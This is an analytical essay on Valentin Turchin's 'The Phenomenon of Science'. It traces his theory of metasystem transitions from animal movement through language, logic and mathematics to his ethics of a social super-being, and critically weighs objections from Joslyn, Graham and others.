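# Valentin Turchin's "The Phenomenon of Science"

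## How the book explains evolution, from movement to human thought

Valentin Turchin (1931–2010), a Soviet physicist who turned to computer science in the 1960s and designed the programming language Refal, had written his book *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977) by about 1970. To find out what scientific knowledge is, Turchin looks at human beings from outside, as combinations of matter that utter words and write symbols, and asks how evolution could have produced such behaviour. Chapters 1 to 5 cover evolution from the first cells to stone tools and industry, chapters 6 to 12 deal with language, logic and mathematics, and chapters 13 and 14 discuss modern science and the human future. Turchin connects these subjects through one idea, the metasystem transition, which he develops in the first five chapters.

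### The cybernetic vocabulary

Turchin takes his terms from cybernetics, the study of control and organization in systems, whatever they are made of. In his first chapter, *The Initial Stages of Evolution*, he defines a system as a material object that consists of other objects, its subsystems, which may have subsystems of their own. Any object qualifies, so the word only marks a relation between a whole and its parts. A state is the condition of a system at a given moment, and the state of the whole is the combined states of its parts. Control is organization in time that serves a purpose. In the simplest case, a control device receives information from several working subsystems, processes it and sends back orders that change their states. Because only the connections between parts matter, the same description can fit a radar circuit and a human nervous system.

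Turchin uses "representation" in two senses. In chapter 2, *Hierarchical Structures*, he imagines a sea animal that does best at 16°C. One of its neurons fires at a rate that depends on the water temperature. Another gets no outside input and fires steadily at the rate that corresponds to 16°C. The animal rises to warmer water or sinks to cooler water until the two rates match. The second neuron's state is a representation because it corresponds to a situation the animal may not be in, and here it serves as a goal. In chapter 3 Turchin widens the word to cover the state of any subsystem of the brain, from a simple sensation to a mental image, and the rest of the theory relies on this wide sense. In his foreword to the book, Loren Graham of Columbia University writes that the Russian *predstavlenie* can apply to both a fish and a person, but "notion", Turchin's first choice in English, sounds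 odd for an amoeba, and "representation" sounds thin for a human idea. Graham thought this was more than a translation problem and saw in it the old dispute about whether psychology reduces to something simpler.

### Why evolution needs hierarchy

Turchin takes as given Darwin's mechanism, in which organisms copy themselves with small random variations and selection preserves the more viable ones. He asks how such a blind process could produce a working nervous system.

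Suppose an animal has *n* receptors, cells that register the environment, and *n* effectors, cells that drive muscles or glands, and each cell is either stimulated or dormant. If every receptor connects to just one effector, each pair can work in two ways (stimulation causes stimulation, or stimulation causes dormancy), so the animal has 2^n possible behaviours. Now suppose the cells form a net in which each effector can depend in any way on all the receptors. The receptors have 2^n joint states, and the net can respond to each with any of the effectors' 2^n joint states, which gives 2^(n·2^n) possible behaviours. For *n* = 2, the pairs allow 4 behaviours and the net allows 256. For *n* = 3, the numbers are 8 and nearly 17 million. For *n* = 100, they are about 10^30 and about 10^(3.8×10^31), which Turchin rounds to 10^(10^32).

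Turchin concludes from this that evolution has favoured centralization, because joining separate circuits into one net vastly enlarges what an animal can do. He also concludes that the search for useful nets must have gone in small pieces, because trial and error could never have gone through all the possible nets, even at a billion a second for every atom in the visible universe over billions of billions of years. He suggests that evolution tries combinations of a few elements, multiplies a combination that proves useful, and then tries combinations of the copies. For example, two light receptors on opposite sides of the body, with one neuron that registers the difference between them, allow an animal to steer towards light. Many such circuits form a first level, and small groups of them can form a second level that detects, say, a spot or the boundary of a shadow.

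Each level also discards information. Turchin gives the example of a device that recognizes drawings of houses. It receives a million bits from its screen, keeps 16,000 after describing the picture as line segments, and keeps 5,830 after describing the segments as triangles, rectangles and parallelograms.

As evidence, Turchin cites recordings that Jerome Lettvin and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made from the frog's optic nerve. They found four types of cell, which respond respectively to lasting contrast, small convex objects, moving edges and sudden darkening. The frog's retina has therefore sorted the image into a few simple concepts before anything reaches the brain. This is good support for layered perception, but weaker support for the claim that only layering would have worked. The enormous number of possible nets rules out blindly trying every one,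 but not gradually improving one net, connection by connection. Turchin also counts as if the animal had to find a single correct net, when a great many might have served it about equally well. The case for hierarchy rests more on how easily evolution can copy and recombine a circuit that already works.

### The metasystem transition and its formulas

Chapter 3, *On the Path Toward the Human Being*, turns this pattern into a general law. At every stage, an organism has a highest controlling device, which is its newest and most complex subsystem. Evolution multiplies this subsystem into many similar ones, A1, A2, A3 and so on, and joins them under a new control subsystem, X. Together they form a metasystem, and the step that produces it is a metasystem transition. Besides this structural definition, Turchin gives a functional one, in which a new activity controls what was previously the highest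 activity, and he writes it as an equation. In chapter 4 he adds that each transition makes something once fixed by external conditions variable and open to trial and error.

**Control of position = movement.** In the earliest cells, the parts that carry out metabolism and reproduction have random positions. Cilia, flagella and cell membranes then move these parts, so the animal can change its position. Even aimless movement is useful, because an amoeba takes in more food when its surface moves relative to the water around it.

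Turchin equates the control of movement with irritability. At this stage, movement begins to vary with the environment. For example, a hydra pricked with a needle squeezes itself into a ball because its receptor cells connect directly to its effectors.

**Control of irritability = complex reflex.** In irritability, each stimulus always produces the same response. Once a nerve net lies between receptors and effectors, the response can also depend on the animal's goal. Turchin's example is a sea animal that moves up when the water is 12°C, but would move down at the same temperature if its internal neuron were set to a goal of 8°C. In the full complex reflex, a stimulus triggers a whole plan of action, as when a cat settles back on its haunches before it springs.

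**Control of reflexes = associating.** Inheritance fixes the nerve net for life, however elaborate it is. Associating forms new connections between representations from individual experience. In Pavlov's experiments, a whistle regularly accompanied food until the dog registered the two as one combined situation and eventually salivated at the whistle alone. Some associations include time. A dog that catches a lump of sugar in the air has a model of the sugar's flight. A model is a system whose states correspond to those of another system and can be used to predict it. For example, a commander who has laid gunpowder under a fortress wall, with a burning candle as the fuse, can keep an identical candle in his tent to tell when the powder will explode. Turchin defines knowledge as the presence of such models in the brain.

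In Turchin's scheme, thinking is the control of associating. An animal can associate only what its environment presents together, whereas a human can connect any representations, such as "an elder tree in the garden and an uncle in Kiev", Turchin's example from chapter 4. Most of these connections are worthless, but a few are useful, as when someone without a hammer looks round the room and drives a nail with a bronze bust of Napoleon.

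Turchin equates culture with the control of thinking. He is less explicit at this step than at any other about what becomes variable, but the best reading is that people's ways of thinking do. He treats language as a shared model of reality, through which a person adopts models built by others and can help to change them.

The structural and functional definitions do not always pick out the same events. The joining of cells into multicellular organisms clearly fits the structural definition, yet Turchin leaves it off his list because irritability already exists in single cells and the change has no functional formula. The later steps fit the functional definition, but their structure is harder to establish. Turchin admits that science knows virtually nothing about how the brains of higher animals are organized, so he infers the new controller from behaviour. At the last step it is hard to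 say what the controller would be, unless it is language itself. *The Metasystem Transition*, a later account by Turchin and the systems scientist Cliff Joslyn on Principia Cybernetica Web, relaxes the structural requirement. A transition may now involve a single controlled system and no copying, and the multicellular organism has become the classic example.

### Imagination as a search

The step to thinking carries the most weight in the book, and Turchin gives it a small formal model. A brain contains a list of situations, and for each one the situations it can reach directly:

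- from A: B, C or D
- from B: E or F
- from D: G, H, I or J
- from H: B or C
- from I: B, C or Z

The creature is in situation A and wants to reach Z. An animal with a direct link from A to Z would act on it at once. This list gives it no such link, so it does nothing or tries the actions it knows in no particular order. A human being imagines moving to B and sees that only E and F would follow, which doesn't help. By imagining other moves in the same way, the person eventually finds the chain A → D → I → Z. One can also work backward from the goal, as Turchin mentions. That is much quicker here, because only I leads to Z, only D leads to I, and A leads to D.

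Humans can join associations already in the brain into a chain that the environment did not supply. Turchin describes a dog that knows it can drag a bench, and that will jump a fence from the bench if somebody puts the bench in the right place, but that will not drag it there unless trained to. However, his own evidence makes the boundary between humans and other animals less sharp than this suggests. He reports that apes stack one cube on another to reach a lure, and split a stick that is too thick to fit into a pipe. He calls these the rudiments of imagination and places the human transition at the point where the ability became important for survival, which makes the difference a matter of degree.

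### Specialization, branching growth and the stairway effect

Subsystems that come under common control tend to specialize. A free-living cell has to do everything for itself, while a muscle cell in a large organism can lose functions its neighbours perform. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Metasystem Transitions in Biology* later softened this claim, calling differentiation typical but not necessary.

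Turchin argues that control begins to form while the subsystems are still few, and that they multiply greatly only afterwards, because control makes additional ones useful. He calls this the law of branching growth of the penultimate level. His main example is the human cerebral cortex, where he takes the brain to store its associations. In his account, once a mechanism could call up and combine associations at will, a larger store became useful. The fossil figures in chapter 5 fit this, with skull capacity rising from 800–900 cm³ in Pithecanthropus to 1,200–1,700 cm³ in modern humans. But they cannot confirm the order of events, since a skull does not show when control of associations began.

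Some transitions, once possible, can be repeated without limit. In *From Step to Step*, Turchin calls this the stairway effect and compares it to a child on a giant staircase, who cannot climb until it is big enough for one step and can then climb them all. His example is toolmaking. Someone who has made tool B to work on objects A can make tool C to produce better Bs, then tool D to improve C, because the same human maker can treat any tool as the next object of work. Repeating this process led to modern industry.

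By this point Turchin is applying the concept of a metasystem transition more loosely. He counts the stone-pointed spear as one, along with farming, metalworking, engines and automation. But a spear has two unlike parts, a point and a pole, rather than many similar subsystems under a new controller. He then calls the transition the "universal quantum of development" and assumes that every qualitative change comes from one at some level of a system. If every novelty counts as a transition, no counterexample to the theory is possible, so it explains less.

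### Joslyn's objections

Joslyn admired the book, and a few years later he became Turchin's collaborator. In a 1986 review, *The Phenomenon of Science, by Valentin F. Turchin*, he nonetheless raised several difficulties, some better supported by the text than others.

Joslyn disliked sentences that give nature aims, such as "Nature's next task is to control it", said of movement. He hoped they were an effect of translation and popular style, and they mostly are. The argument still works if we say instead that animals whose movements depended on their surroundings fed better and left more offspring. Graham also states in the foreword that, for Turchin, evolution has no goals. Joslyn does not mention a more serious problem. Turchin promises in chapter 1 to show that each stage follows "inevitably" from the one before, but selection explains why a useful change persists once it has occurred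 and does not guarantee that it will occur. Turchin's own examples count against inevitability. The hydra has stayed at the simple reflex, and ants formed societies but then, as he says himself, ran into a blind alley. It also does not help that he writes in chapter 14 of a "majestic general plan", even if he calls the plan probabilistic.

Joslyn's best objection is to the last formula. A new level is supposed to appear after the subsystems it controls, but mind and culture undoubtedly arose together, and other primates may also have a rudimentary culture. Turchin can partly answer this. Under his branching law, control begins to appear early, while the controlled level is still growing, so the theory predicts some overlap. In chapter 5 he also says that toolmaking developed in parallel with human mental capacities throughout the Lower Paleolithic, which he dates from about 700,000 to 40,000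 years ago. But the theory also requires thinking to be a separate stage, and Turchin holds that a human being before society is "nothing but the possibility" of a human being in the full sense. On that view, no creature reached the sixth stage without the seventh, and the order of the last two formulas looks more logical than historical.

Joslyn's next point is that the origin of life is missing from the transitions. He is right, although the book does include it. Turchin begins his first stage with large molecules that copy themselves, but he offers no formula for how that stage arose, and the first transition he names is movement. Graham's foreword lists the origin of life among the transitions, but chapter 3 does not. The gap is hard to fill because Turchin's mechanism works by copying and selection, and before the first replicating molecules there was nothing to copy. Joslyn suggested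 looking to Ilya Prigogine's work on chemical systems far from equilibrium, in which order can appear without selection. The manifesto Joslyn later wrote with Turchin, published on Principia Cybernetica Web, counts the formation of self-duplicating molecules as a metasystem transition. Jon Umerez and Alvaro Moreno argued that the origin of life was the first such transition in a special issue on "The Quantum of Evolution".

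Joslyn writes that the book never mentions entropy and brings in information only in passing, which is wrong in detail but right in substance. Chapter 14 names the law of increasing entropy once, in a list of laws that forbid things. Chapter 1 has a whole section on information, in which Turchin defines the quantity needed to put a system into one definite state out of *N* equally likely ones as log *N*, so that the amounts for independent subsystems add up. But he hardly uses this measure afterward. None of the six formulas contains a quantity of information, and he never calculates the entropies of systems and subsystems that Joslyn wanted, which might have given "specialization" and "control" a measurable sense. The argument for hierarchy could also have used the measure. Singling out one net for 100 receptors and 100 effectors takes 100 bits if they are joined in pairs, and about 1.3×10^32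 bits if any connections are allowed.

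## Language, logic and mathematics as extensions of the brain

In chapter 4, Turchin gives language two functions, communication and modelling. Someone who warns a neighbour about wolves in the forest shares a model that is already in their own brain. Animals also signal to one another, but humans invent names. Turchin counts this as a simple case of controlled associating, since the word "lion" has nothing in common with a lion. Language also lets people build models that no brain could hold unaided.

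Turchin's example is a scout called Uu, who lies behind an oak and watches a cave across the river. Men from a hostile tribe keep going in and out. Uu bends one finger for each man who enters and unbends one for each who leaves. If five enter, two leave and four more enter, he has seven bent fingers and knows that seven men are in the cave, although he can't see them. The fingers are a model because each state of his hands corresponds to a state of the cave, and each movement of a finger to a man entering or leaving. Uu has reason to count even if he never reports to anyone, because the number affects what he should do next. Turchin thinks an astronomer who calculates where a planet will be next month is doing essentially the same thing.

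Uu needs his fingers because people can recognize only about four objects at a glance. If three men go in and two come out, he knows without counting that one is left. If 25 go in and 13 or 14 come out, his brain has no ready-made concept for the result. In chapter 9, Turchin finds this limit odd. The eye can distinguish hundreds of separate objects, and counting them should take a simpler mechanism than telling them apart, so we might expect to tell 200 objects from 201 as easily as two from three. He notes that the limit is about the same for knocks on a door, and guesses that the brain turns a group of objects into a sequence in time before it registers their number. Fingers, pebbles and numerals replace the recognizers that the brain lacks. He therefore calls language a continuation of the brain, as a tool is a continuation of the hand.

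Turchin defines language broadly, as any set of objects that stand for other objects, so even a row of bent fingers counts. This lets him treat a tally, an equation and a physical theory as the same kind of thing.

### Concepts as sets, and where sets fall short

In chapter 2, Turchin connects language with the brain's recognizers by defining a concept as a set of situations. Someone has the concept "rectangle" if they can tell which pictures belong to the set of rectangles. Logical words then correspond to operations on sets. "Not A" is the complement of A, which contains everything outside it. "A or B" is the union, which contains whatever belongs to at least one of the two sets. "A and B" is the intersection, which contains whatever belongs to both. For example, the intersection of the rectangles and the rhombuses is the set of squares.

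Chapter 6 extends this to deduction. Turchin draws a large square whose points represent all conceivable situations. "All men are mortal" means that the area for "man" lies inside the area for "mortal". "Socrates is a man" puts the area for "Socrates" inside the area for "man". The area for "Socrates" must therefore lie inside the area for "mortal", which is the conclusion of the syllogism.

The method fails for the word "inside". If a spot in a picture lies inside one contour and outside another, nobody can say whether the picture belongs to the set of "inside" situations, because the word applies to a pair of objects in the picture and not to the picture as a whole. Modern logic therefore uses predicates, which are expressions with empty places for objects, such as "red (x)" or "inside (x, y)". It joins statements with connectives such as "and", and uses quantifiers to say that something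 holds for all objects or for at least one.

To infer from "Ivan is Peter's brother" that Peter is Ivan's brother, we need the unstated premise that, for any two males *x* and *y*, if *x* is *y*'s brother, then *y* is *x*'s brother. We could still use only sets by treating Ivan and Peter as an ordered pair with a single attribute, as mathematicians do when they define relations as sets of ordered pairs. Turchin objects that Ivan's being Peter's brother and Peter's being Ivan's brother then look like two unconnected attributes of the pair, which hides the symmetry that makes the inference work. He uses the same analysis against uncritical followers of Hegel, who might see a contradiction in the number 1,000 being both large and small. There is no contradiction, because "large" means "larger than something".

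### When people examine their own language

Because nobody can look into another person's brain to see what a word evokes there, people need an outward test of meaning. In chapter 7, Turchin finds it in "yes" and "no". A child learns to say yes when someone points at a cat and says "this is a cat", and no when the person says the same thing while pointing at a dog. These answers concern the fit between a sentence and the world, so he counts them as the first metasystem transition within language.

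Constructs are higher-level concepts that depend on other pieces of language. Nobody could have the concept "spatial relation" without words such as "inside" and "between", and 137 means something only as the number after 136. Turchin calls a model built from constructs a theory. He therefore treats thinking in words as primarily an activity with spoken or written objects. For example, even someone who can multiply small numbers mentally asks for pencil and paper for larger ones.

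If people think with language, the language they have may affect what they think. Turchin takes this idea from the American linguists Edward Sapir and Benjamin Lee Whorf. Whorf pointed out that English speakers say "ten days" just as they say "ten men", although ten days cannot form a group. According to him, speakers of Hopi, a Native American language, say instead that someone left after the tenth day, and Hopi verbs have no past, present or future tense. Turchin accepts that Europeans got their picture of time as a measurable substance partly from grammar, but he thinks Whorf underrates the nervous system, which organizes impressions before people put them into words. He also defends the European picture as a useful model that Einstein could later improve, and argues that exact science would not have existed without it.

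Languages may influence thought, but Whorf's account of Hopi is poor evidence for it. The linguist Ekkehart Malotki contradicted it in *Hopi Time* (1983), which documented Hopi units of time, counted days and verb forms that mark the future.

In chapter 8, Turchin distinguishes two ways of thinking by whether people examine their language. In precritical thinking, people use words without asking how words relate to things, so the link between a name and its bearer seems as physical as the link between lightning and thunder. His evidence comes largely from reports collected by the French scholar Lucien Lévy-Bruhl. In Dahomey, in West Africa, people kept the king's birth name secret so that no one could use it to harm him. A Mandan man in North America said that the artist George Catlin had put many buffalo in his book by drawing them, leaving fewer to eat. Turchin explains belief in spirits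 in a similar way. People call the difference between a living person and a dead one the "soul", then assume that the name must refer to a thing.

Critical thinking begins when people ask why they speak as they do and compare their explanation with alternatives. Turchin considers the transition to critical thinking complete in Greece about 2,500 years ago, when philosophy, logic and mathematical proof appeared.

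Turchin's evidence for two kinds of thinking is weak. Much of it comes from colonial-era travellers and missionaries, and Lévy-Bruhl himself gave up the idea of a distinct "prelogical" mentality in notebooks published after his death. One of Turchin's own stories also counts against the distinction. A man with a fetish that was supposed to make him invulnerable had himself shot in the arm, and the bullet broke the bone. The sorcerer explained that the man had broken a sexual prohibition, and everyone was satisfied. But the man had carried out a test, and the sorcerer's reply resembles what Turchin says in chapter 13 about physicists, who first adjust something else to save the general principles when a prediction fails. The two cases differ in whether anyone proposes a rival explanation and compares it with the accepted one. That depends at least as much on a society's institutions as on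 how its members think.

### Mathematics from counting to Descartes

Turchin bases his history of mathematics on a scheme he describes in Chapter 9. In this scheme, we encode a situation in signs, convert the signs by some rule, and decode the result to learn about a situation we haven't seen yet. For example, a farmer has a field 60 paces long and 25 wide, and expects one bushel of wheat per square pace. He describes the field as 60 × 25, converts this to 1,500, and reads the result as a prediction of 1,500 bushels. Each advance in mathematics makes part of this activity into an object of study.

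Counting is the first example. People matched things with fingers or pebbles long before they had words for large numbers. Number words and numerals turned the result into an object that people could record and calculate with. The Babylonians used a base-60 system in which a digit's value depended on its place, but for a long time they had no sign for an empty place, so 61 and 3,601 could look the same. Indian mathematicians later combined place value with a zero and a base of ten. Running a calculation backwards produced equations. For example, a farmer who wants 1,500 bushels from a field 25 paces wide has to find its length.

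The Egyptians and Babylonians used formulas as recipes, some of which were wrong. One Egyptian rule gave the area of any four-sided field as the average of one pair of opposite sides multiplied by the average of the other pair. For a rhombus with sides of 10 paces and an angle of 30°, the rule gives 100 square paces, twice the true area. The Greeks made mathematical statements themselves an object of study and asked which follow from others. They could also prove results that no measurement could give. Suppose the diagonal and side of a square were in the ratio *m*:*n*, in lowest terms. By Pythagoras's theorem *m*² = 2*n*², so *m* is even and equals 2*k* for some whole number *k*. Then *n*² = 2*k*², so *n* is even too, which contradicts the assumption of lowest terms. The ratio of the diagonal to the side therefore cannot be expressed in whole numbers.

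In chapter 11, Turchin argues that Greek philosophy then blocked the next step. Followers of Plato regarded numbers and figures as real things in a world of ideas, but one cannot picture a relation between two lengths as a thing. The Greeks therefore used rectangles and squares to express what we write as (*a* + *b*)(*a* − *b*) = *a*² − *b*². The historian B. L. van der Waerden, whom Turchin quotes, thought that such methods could handle equations of at most the fourth degree, and that only a genius could take them that far. Historians have disputed this reading. Sabetai Unguru, in *On the Need to Rewrite the History of Greek Mathematics* (1975), objected that van der Waerden and others had read modern algebra into texts that were simply geometry. If he was right, it is a mistake to say that the Greeks failed to find a language for their algebra.

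In Turchin's account, solving an equation is still arithmetic. Algebra begins when people study equations themselves and the rules for transforming them. In the ninth century al-Khwarizmi described two such rules in ordinary words. In modern notation, the first turns 7*x* − 11 = 5*x* − 3 into 7*x* + 3 = 5*x* + 11 by moving the subtracted terms across. The second removes equal amounts from both sides, which leaves 2*x* = 8. François Viète completed the change to algebra in the late sixteenth century by using letters for known quantities as well as unknown ones, so that a single line could represent a whole class of equations.

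Viète's letters still meant lengths, areas and volumes, so he could not add a length to an area. René Descartes removed this restriction in 1637 by choosing one line as the unit. The product of lines *a* and *b* is then the line *x* for which *x* is to *a* as *b* is to the unit. If *a* is 3 units long and *b* is 4, their product is a line of 12 units rather than a rectangle, so it can be added to any other line. Measuring one length by another had been an activity, and Descartes turned the resulting relation into an object with its own symbol. √2 could now be treated like 4/5, because both express relations between quantities. Pierre de Fermat's coordinate geometry was almost the same, but he kept the Greek meaning of the symbols, so Turchin ranks Descartes's step much higher.

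### Formalized language and the study of proof

Descartes's algebra was an early formalized language, one whose rules refer only to the form of its signs, so that a machine could apply them. The rules need not dictate every move. As in chess, they may only say which moves are legal. In chapter 12, Turchin classifies linguistic activity by whether its language is formalized and by whether it is abstract, meaning rich in constructs:

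| | Concrete language | Abstract language |
|---|---|---|
| **Not formalized** | Art | Philosophy |
| **Formalized** | Descriptive sciences | Theoretical sciences, above all mathematics |

Turchin treats the boundary between philosophy and science as a matter of degree. In his view, new theories begin as philosophy and become science as people formalize them. People can use a second language to study a formalized language, and a third to study the second, which produces the stairway effect he had found in toolmaking.

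The axiomatic method was one such step. Nikolai Lobachevsky, János Bolyai and Carl Friedrich Gauss developed a consistent geometry in which the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180°. An experiment can show whether light rays behave like straight lines in this geometry or in Euclid's, but it cannot refute either geometry as mathematics. Mathematicians had previously reasoned from axioms about lines they thought they understood. Now they studied the systems of axioms themselves, and a "line" was anything that satisfied them. Algebra changed in the same way, from calculating with numbers to studying operations on objects of any kind.

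Metamathematics made proof itself an object of study. David Hilbert, from whose terminology Turchin derived the word "metasystem", wanted to show that systems of axioms were free of contradiction, which had become urgent because of paradoxes in set theory. Bertrand Russell's paradox concerns the set of all sets that do not contain themselves, which contains itself if and only if it does not. In a formal system, a proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is a premise, a logical axiom or the result of applying a rule to earlier formulas. Whether a theory is consistent then becomes a question about whether the rules for manipulating strings of signs can produce both a formula and its negation. Turchin notes that many results in metamathematics were negative. The most famous is Kurt Gödel's theorem of 1931 that no consistent system of the usual kind that contains enough arithmetic can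 prove its own consistency.

Bourbaki, a group of mostly French mathematicians who began publishing a joint treatise in 1939, applied the same attitude to mathematics as a whole. They studied the relations between theories and built the branches of mathematics from a few basic types of structure, such as algebraic operations, order and continuity. Turchin regards their treatise as an important stage in mathematicians' awareness that they work with a language.

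### How theories predict, and the case for metascience

Science adds controlled observation to formalized language. In chapter 13, Turchin says an experiment differs from simple observation because a theory determines what to arrange and what to look for. The theory works like the farmer's calculation, but takes more steps to convert the description into a prediction. He judges a theory's most general principles by how useful they are, not by whether they are true or false. As an example, he cites Einstein's remark that Newton's mechanics and general relativity rest on the same facts but start from almost opposite principles.

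Turchin gives three criteria for choosing between theories. A theory should cover many facts and predict new ones, be simple to use, and be "dynamic", a term he takes from the philosopher Philipp Frank for a theory's fitness to expand into unknown territory. He considers this last criterion decisive. Copernicus's astronomy was more dynamic than Ptolemy's because it led to Newton's laws, but astronomers choosing between them in 1600 could not have known that it would. Turchin says scientists sense a theory's promise as beauty, and admits they may be wrong.

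As principles become more abstract, they move further from direct testing, and a new guess is less likely to succeed. At the end of the chapter, Turchin therefore calls for a metascience, in which scientists would study and control the construction of theories much as Hilbert studied proofs. He starts from Niels Bohr's remark that a proposed theory of particles might not be crazy enough to be correct. With a metascience, physicists would no longer have to wait for someone to have a crazy idea. But Hilbert could study proofs mathematically because they already followed exact rules. Turchin himself says that new theories begin in philosophical thinking that has not yet been formalized, so a metascience would have to deal with the part of science that is hardest to put into rules.

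### Does the metasystem transition explain this history?

In chapter 8, Turchin says that he wants to describe what happened from a systems point of view, and he leaves the historical circumstances aside. Much of his history is description. When he does explain something, the explanation usually comes from outside his systems theory. For example, he attributes the halt in Greek mathematics to Plato's philosophy and the spread of algebra to convenient notation. Both explanations would work equally well without the term "metasystem transition".

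The law of branching growth adds the expectation that the controlled level will expand once a controlling level has begun to form. Algebra fits this well. The Babylonians solved quadratic equations for well over a thousand years without any radical change in their mathematics, but new kinds of equation and number multiplied once people studied equations themselves. Greek geometry is harder to explain, because it halted after Apollonius, around 200 BC, even though the Greeks had already made the transition to proof. A theory that needs a separate cause for each halt cannot predict which transitions will lead to growth.

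Turchin also uses the word "control" less exactly here. In chapter 12, he concedes that axiomatic theories, strictly speaking, form a hierarchy of complexity and not of control. Group theory describes patterns in arithmetic but does not control how people calculate. He restores the levels by considering how people use the theories, since shopkeepers use arithmetic and theoretical physicists use group theory. This ordering is reasonable, but it does not show control as he defined it in chapter 1.

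Turchin made the idea more exact when he used it to build things. *The Concept of a Supercompiler* (1986) describes a program that takes another program as input, traces its possible computations in general form, and writes an equivalent program that does less redundant work. Turchin also held that infinite sets are only linguistic objects, and in *A Constructive Interpretation of the Full Set Theory* (1987) he used this view to interpret the standard axioms in terms of finite constructions and potential infinity. He offered a proof that the axioms are consistent, which by Gödel's theorem has to rely on principles beyond the axioms themselves.

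## The closing chapter on human integration and freedom

In Turchin's scheme, the transition that produced culture is still going on. Chapter 14, which shares the book's title, is about where it might lead and how people should live in the meantime.

### Society as a single organism

At the end of chapter 4, Turchin suggests viewing human society as one super-being. Its body consists of everyone's bodies and the things people have made, such as clothing, houses, machines and books. Its physiology is that of all these people plus their culture, which governs what they do with their surroundings and how they think. Language is its nervous system. An anthill is also a single organism in this sense, but ants cooperate only in the lowest functions and never build models of the world together.

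In Chapter 14, Turchin describes science as the super-being's brain, a "super-brain" that belongs to humanity as a whole. He supports this with growth rates: scientific articles were doubling in number every 12 to 15 years, and population, production and science were growing at rates of roughly 1:2:4. He thinks this is healthy, as in an organism whose muscles grow faster than its body and whose brain grows faster than its muscles. But fast growth doesn't show that science is a brain, because any successful new activity outgrows the economy around it for a while, as air travel was doing in the same decades.

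If society is literally an organism, something should control it. William Powers, the founder of perceptual control theory, denied that anything does. He held that control requires a goal, a sensor, a device that compares the sensor's reading with the goal, and a means of acting on the difference, and that societies, unlike individuals, have none of these. The systems theorist Francis Heylighen and the psychologist Donald Campbell report this objection in *Selection of Organization at the Social Level* (1995) and take a middle position. They count as social control anything that makes people act more for the benefit of their group than they otherwise would. But they find human groups much fuzzier than organisms, since it is unclear, for example, whether an employee watching television at home still belongs to the firm. They also find these groups only weakly integrated, because their members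 still compete with each other. Heylighen later wrote in *The Global Superorganism* (2007) that descriptions of society as an organism, including Turchin's, mostly remain metaphors without precise mechanisms.

Joslyn applied his objection, that mind and culture arose together, to the super-being in particular. He added that the individual and the collective coexist in almost all species. This weakens the comparison with the first multicellular organisms. Cells lived alone for a very long time before some of them joined together, but human beings descend from animals that already lived in groups, so there were never independent people for society to integrate.

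Graham thought most Marxists would also reject the super-being, although he noted that early Soviet Marxism had an underground tradition of "God-building", which made humanity's collective future an object of religious feeling.

In chapter 4, Turchin warns that a vulgarized form of the analogy can easily lead to the idea of a "fascist-type totalitarian state", but replies that the possibility of vulgarizing a theory is no argument against its truth. He is right, but the danger is not limited to vulgar versions. Turchin also writes that human beings matter only to the extent that they matter to society, though he adds that someone may oppose everybody alive and still serve society's development. In a real dispute, however, somebody has to decide whether the dissenter is doing so, and governments are usually confident that they can judge this.

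### The work left for people

The growth of science also left scientists unable to keep up with new work, even in narrow fields. By the 1960s, journals had published about six million articles and were adding 500,000 a year. Turchin cites American estimates that researchers could have skipped 10 to 20 per cent of their work if they had known what others had already done. Examiners rejected 40 per cent of applications for inventors' certificates for coal-cutting machines as repetitions in 1946, and 85 per cent in 1961.

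Turchin's remedy is to formalize the language of science completely. Machines could then store and find results and carry out simple conversions. They would also deal with nature directly, like the equipment he mentions that scans photographs for the tracks of elementary particles. He expects machines eventually to devise experiments by following recommendations from metascience. People would move up to work that is still creative. Once they discovered its rules, machines would take over that work too, so the boundary between creative and uncreative work would keep rising.

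As Turchin predicted, machines have taken over much routine work. He also expected them to need a completely formalized language to sort and search the literature, but computers now do this with articles in ordinary prose.

It is less clear what could count against his forecast for people. Turchin defines creativity as a metasystem transition, an act that goes beyond an existing system of control. If everything a machine does falls within the system that controls it, machines are uncreative by definition and some creative work will always remain for people. But Turchin also says that the same act can be creative the first time and mechanical when somebody repeats it by known rules, and a machine could be creative by that criterion. The two criteria give different results for the 2026 AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a problem about the limits of efficient approximation. The specialist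 Dana Moshkovitz said the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", as Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). One could insist that a machine that invents something is still working within the system its designers gave it, but then no achievement by a machine could refute the forecast. To make it testable, Turchin would have had to name some kind of work that machines would not do, and he names none.

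### From evolution to a highest good

Turchin thinks nobody can plan science apart from production, politics and ideology, so he extends his call for scientific control of science to all of society. Such control must serve some goal, and he admits that science cannot supply the ultimate one.

Turchin explains why people need a supreme goal. For an animal, good is whatever satisfies it, and it cannot change what satisfies it. Human culture changes what satisfies people. A hunter's pride in his endurance, for example, can outweigh his hunger and cold. People in early societies took the resulting norms for granted. With critical thinking, they realized that they could influence their own desires, and so had to ask what they *should* want. Logic cannot settle this, because a goal can only follow from another goal.

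Some people reply that human nature already contains a desire for knowledge, beauty, justice and love. Turchin objects that children who grow up among animals show no such values. In his view, we inherit only the ability to control our associations, which permits many ways of life without prescribing any. His evidence is poor, because children who grow up without human company don't learn to speak either, and this doesn't show that humans have no inborn capacity for language. His better argument is that an inborn "general foundation" for values explains little until someone specifies what it contains and how it leads to the values we see.

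His own argument runs as follows:

1. Science can tell people what exists and what will happen if they act in a certain way. It cannot tell them what to do unless they already have a goal, just as a railway timetable is no help to someone who doesn't know where they are going.
2. Evolution tends towards more complex organization. This law is only probabilistic, but it rules some things out, and teachings whose goals conflict with it will eventually disappear.
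3. Human beings know that they will die, and they want something of themselves to last.
4. The soul cannot outlive the body, so a person can last only through what he or she has created. To last forever, this contribution must be constructive.
5. The highest good is therefore a constructive contribution to the evolution of the universe.

The third step depends on an act of will. After the second, Turchin asks why he should care about the plan of evolution, and he agrees that the plan itself gives him no reason to. The motive is the "will to immortality", which he considers normal in human beings. If someone lacks it, no knowledge or logic can make them accept the conclusion. Graham's foreword says Turchin believes that ethical behaviour can emerge from an evolutionary scheme, but this description leaves out the free choice.

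Because of the act of will, Turchin doesn't simply derive an "ought" from an "is". But the second step is meant to show which teachings deserve support, and survival is a bad guide to that. A teaching may last because its followers won wars or had many children. Religions that promise life after death have lasted for thousands of years, although Turchin thinks the promise is meaningless. Ants have survived for more than 100 million years in what he calls a blind alley. If he replied that ants and false promises will disappear eventually, nobody could use survival to judge between the teachings that exist now.

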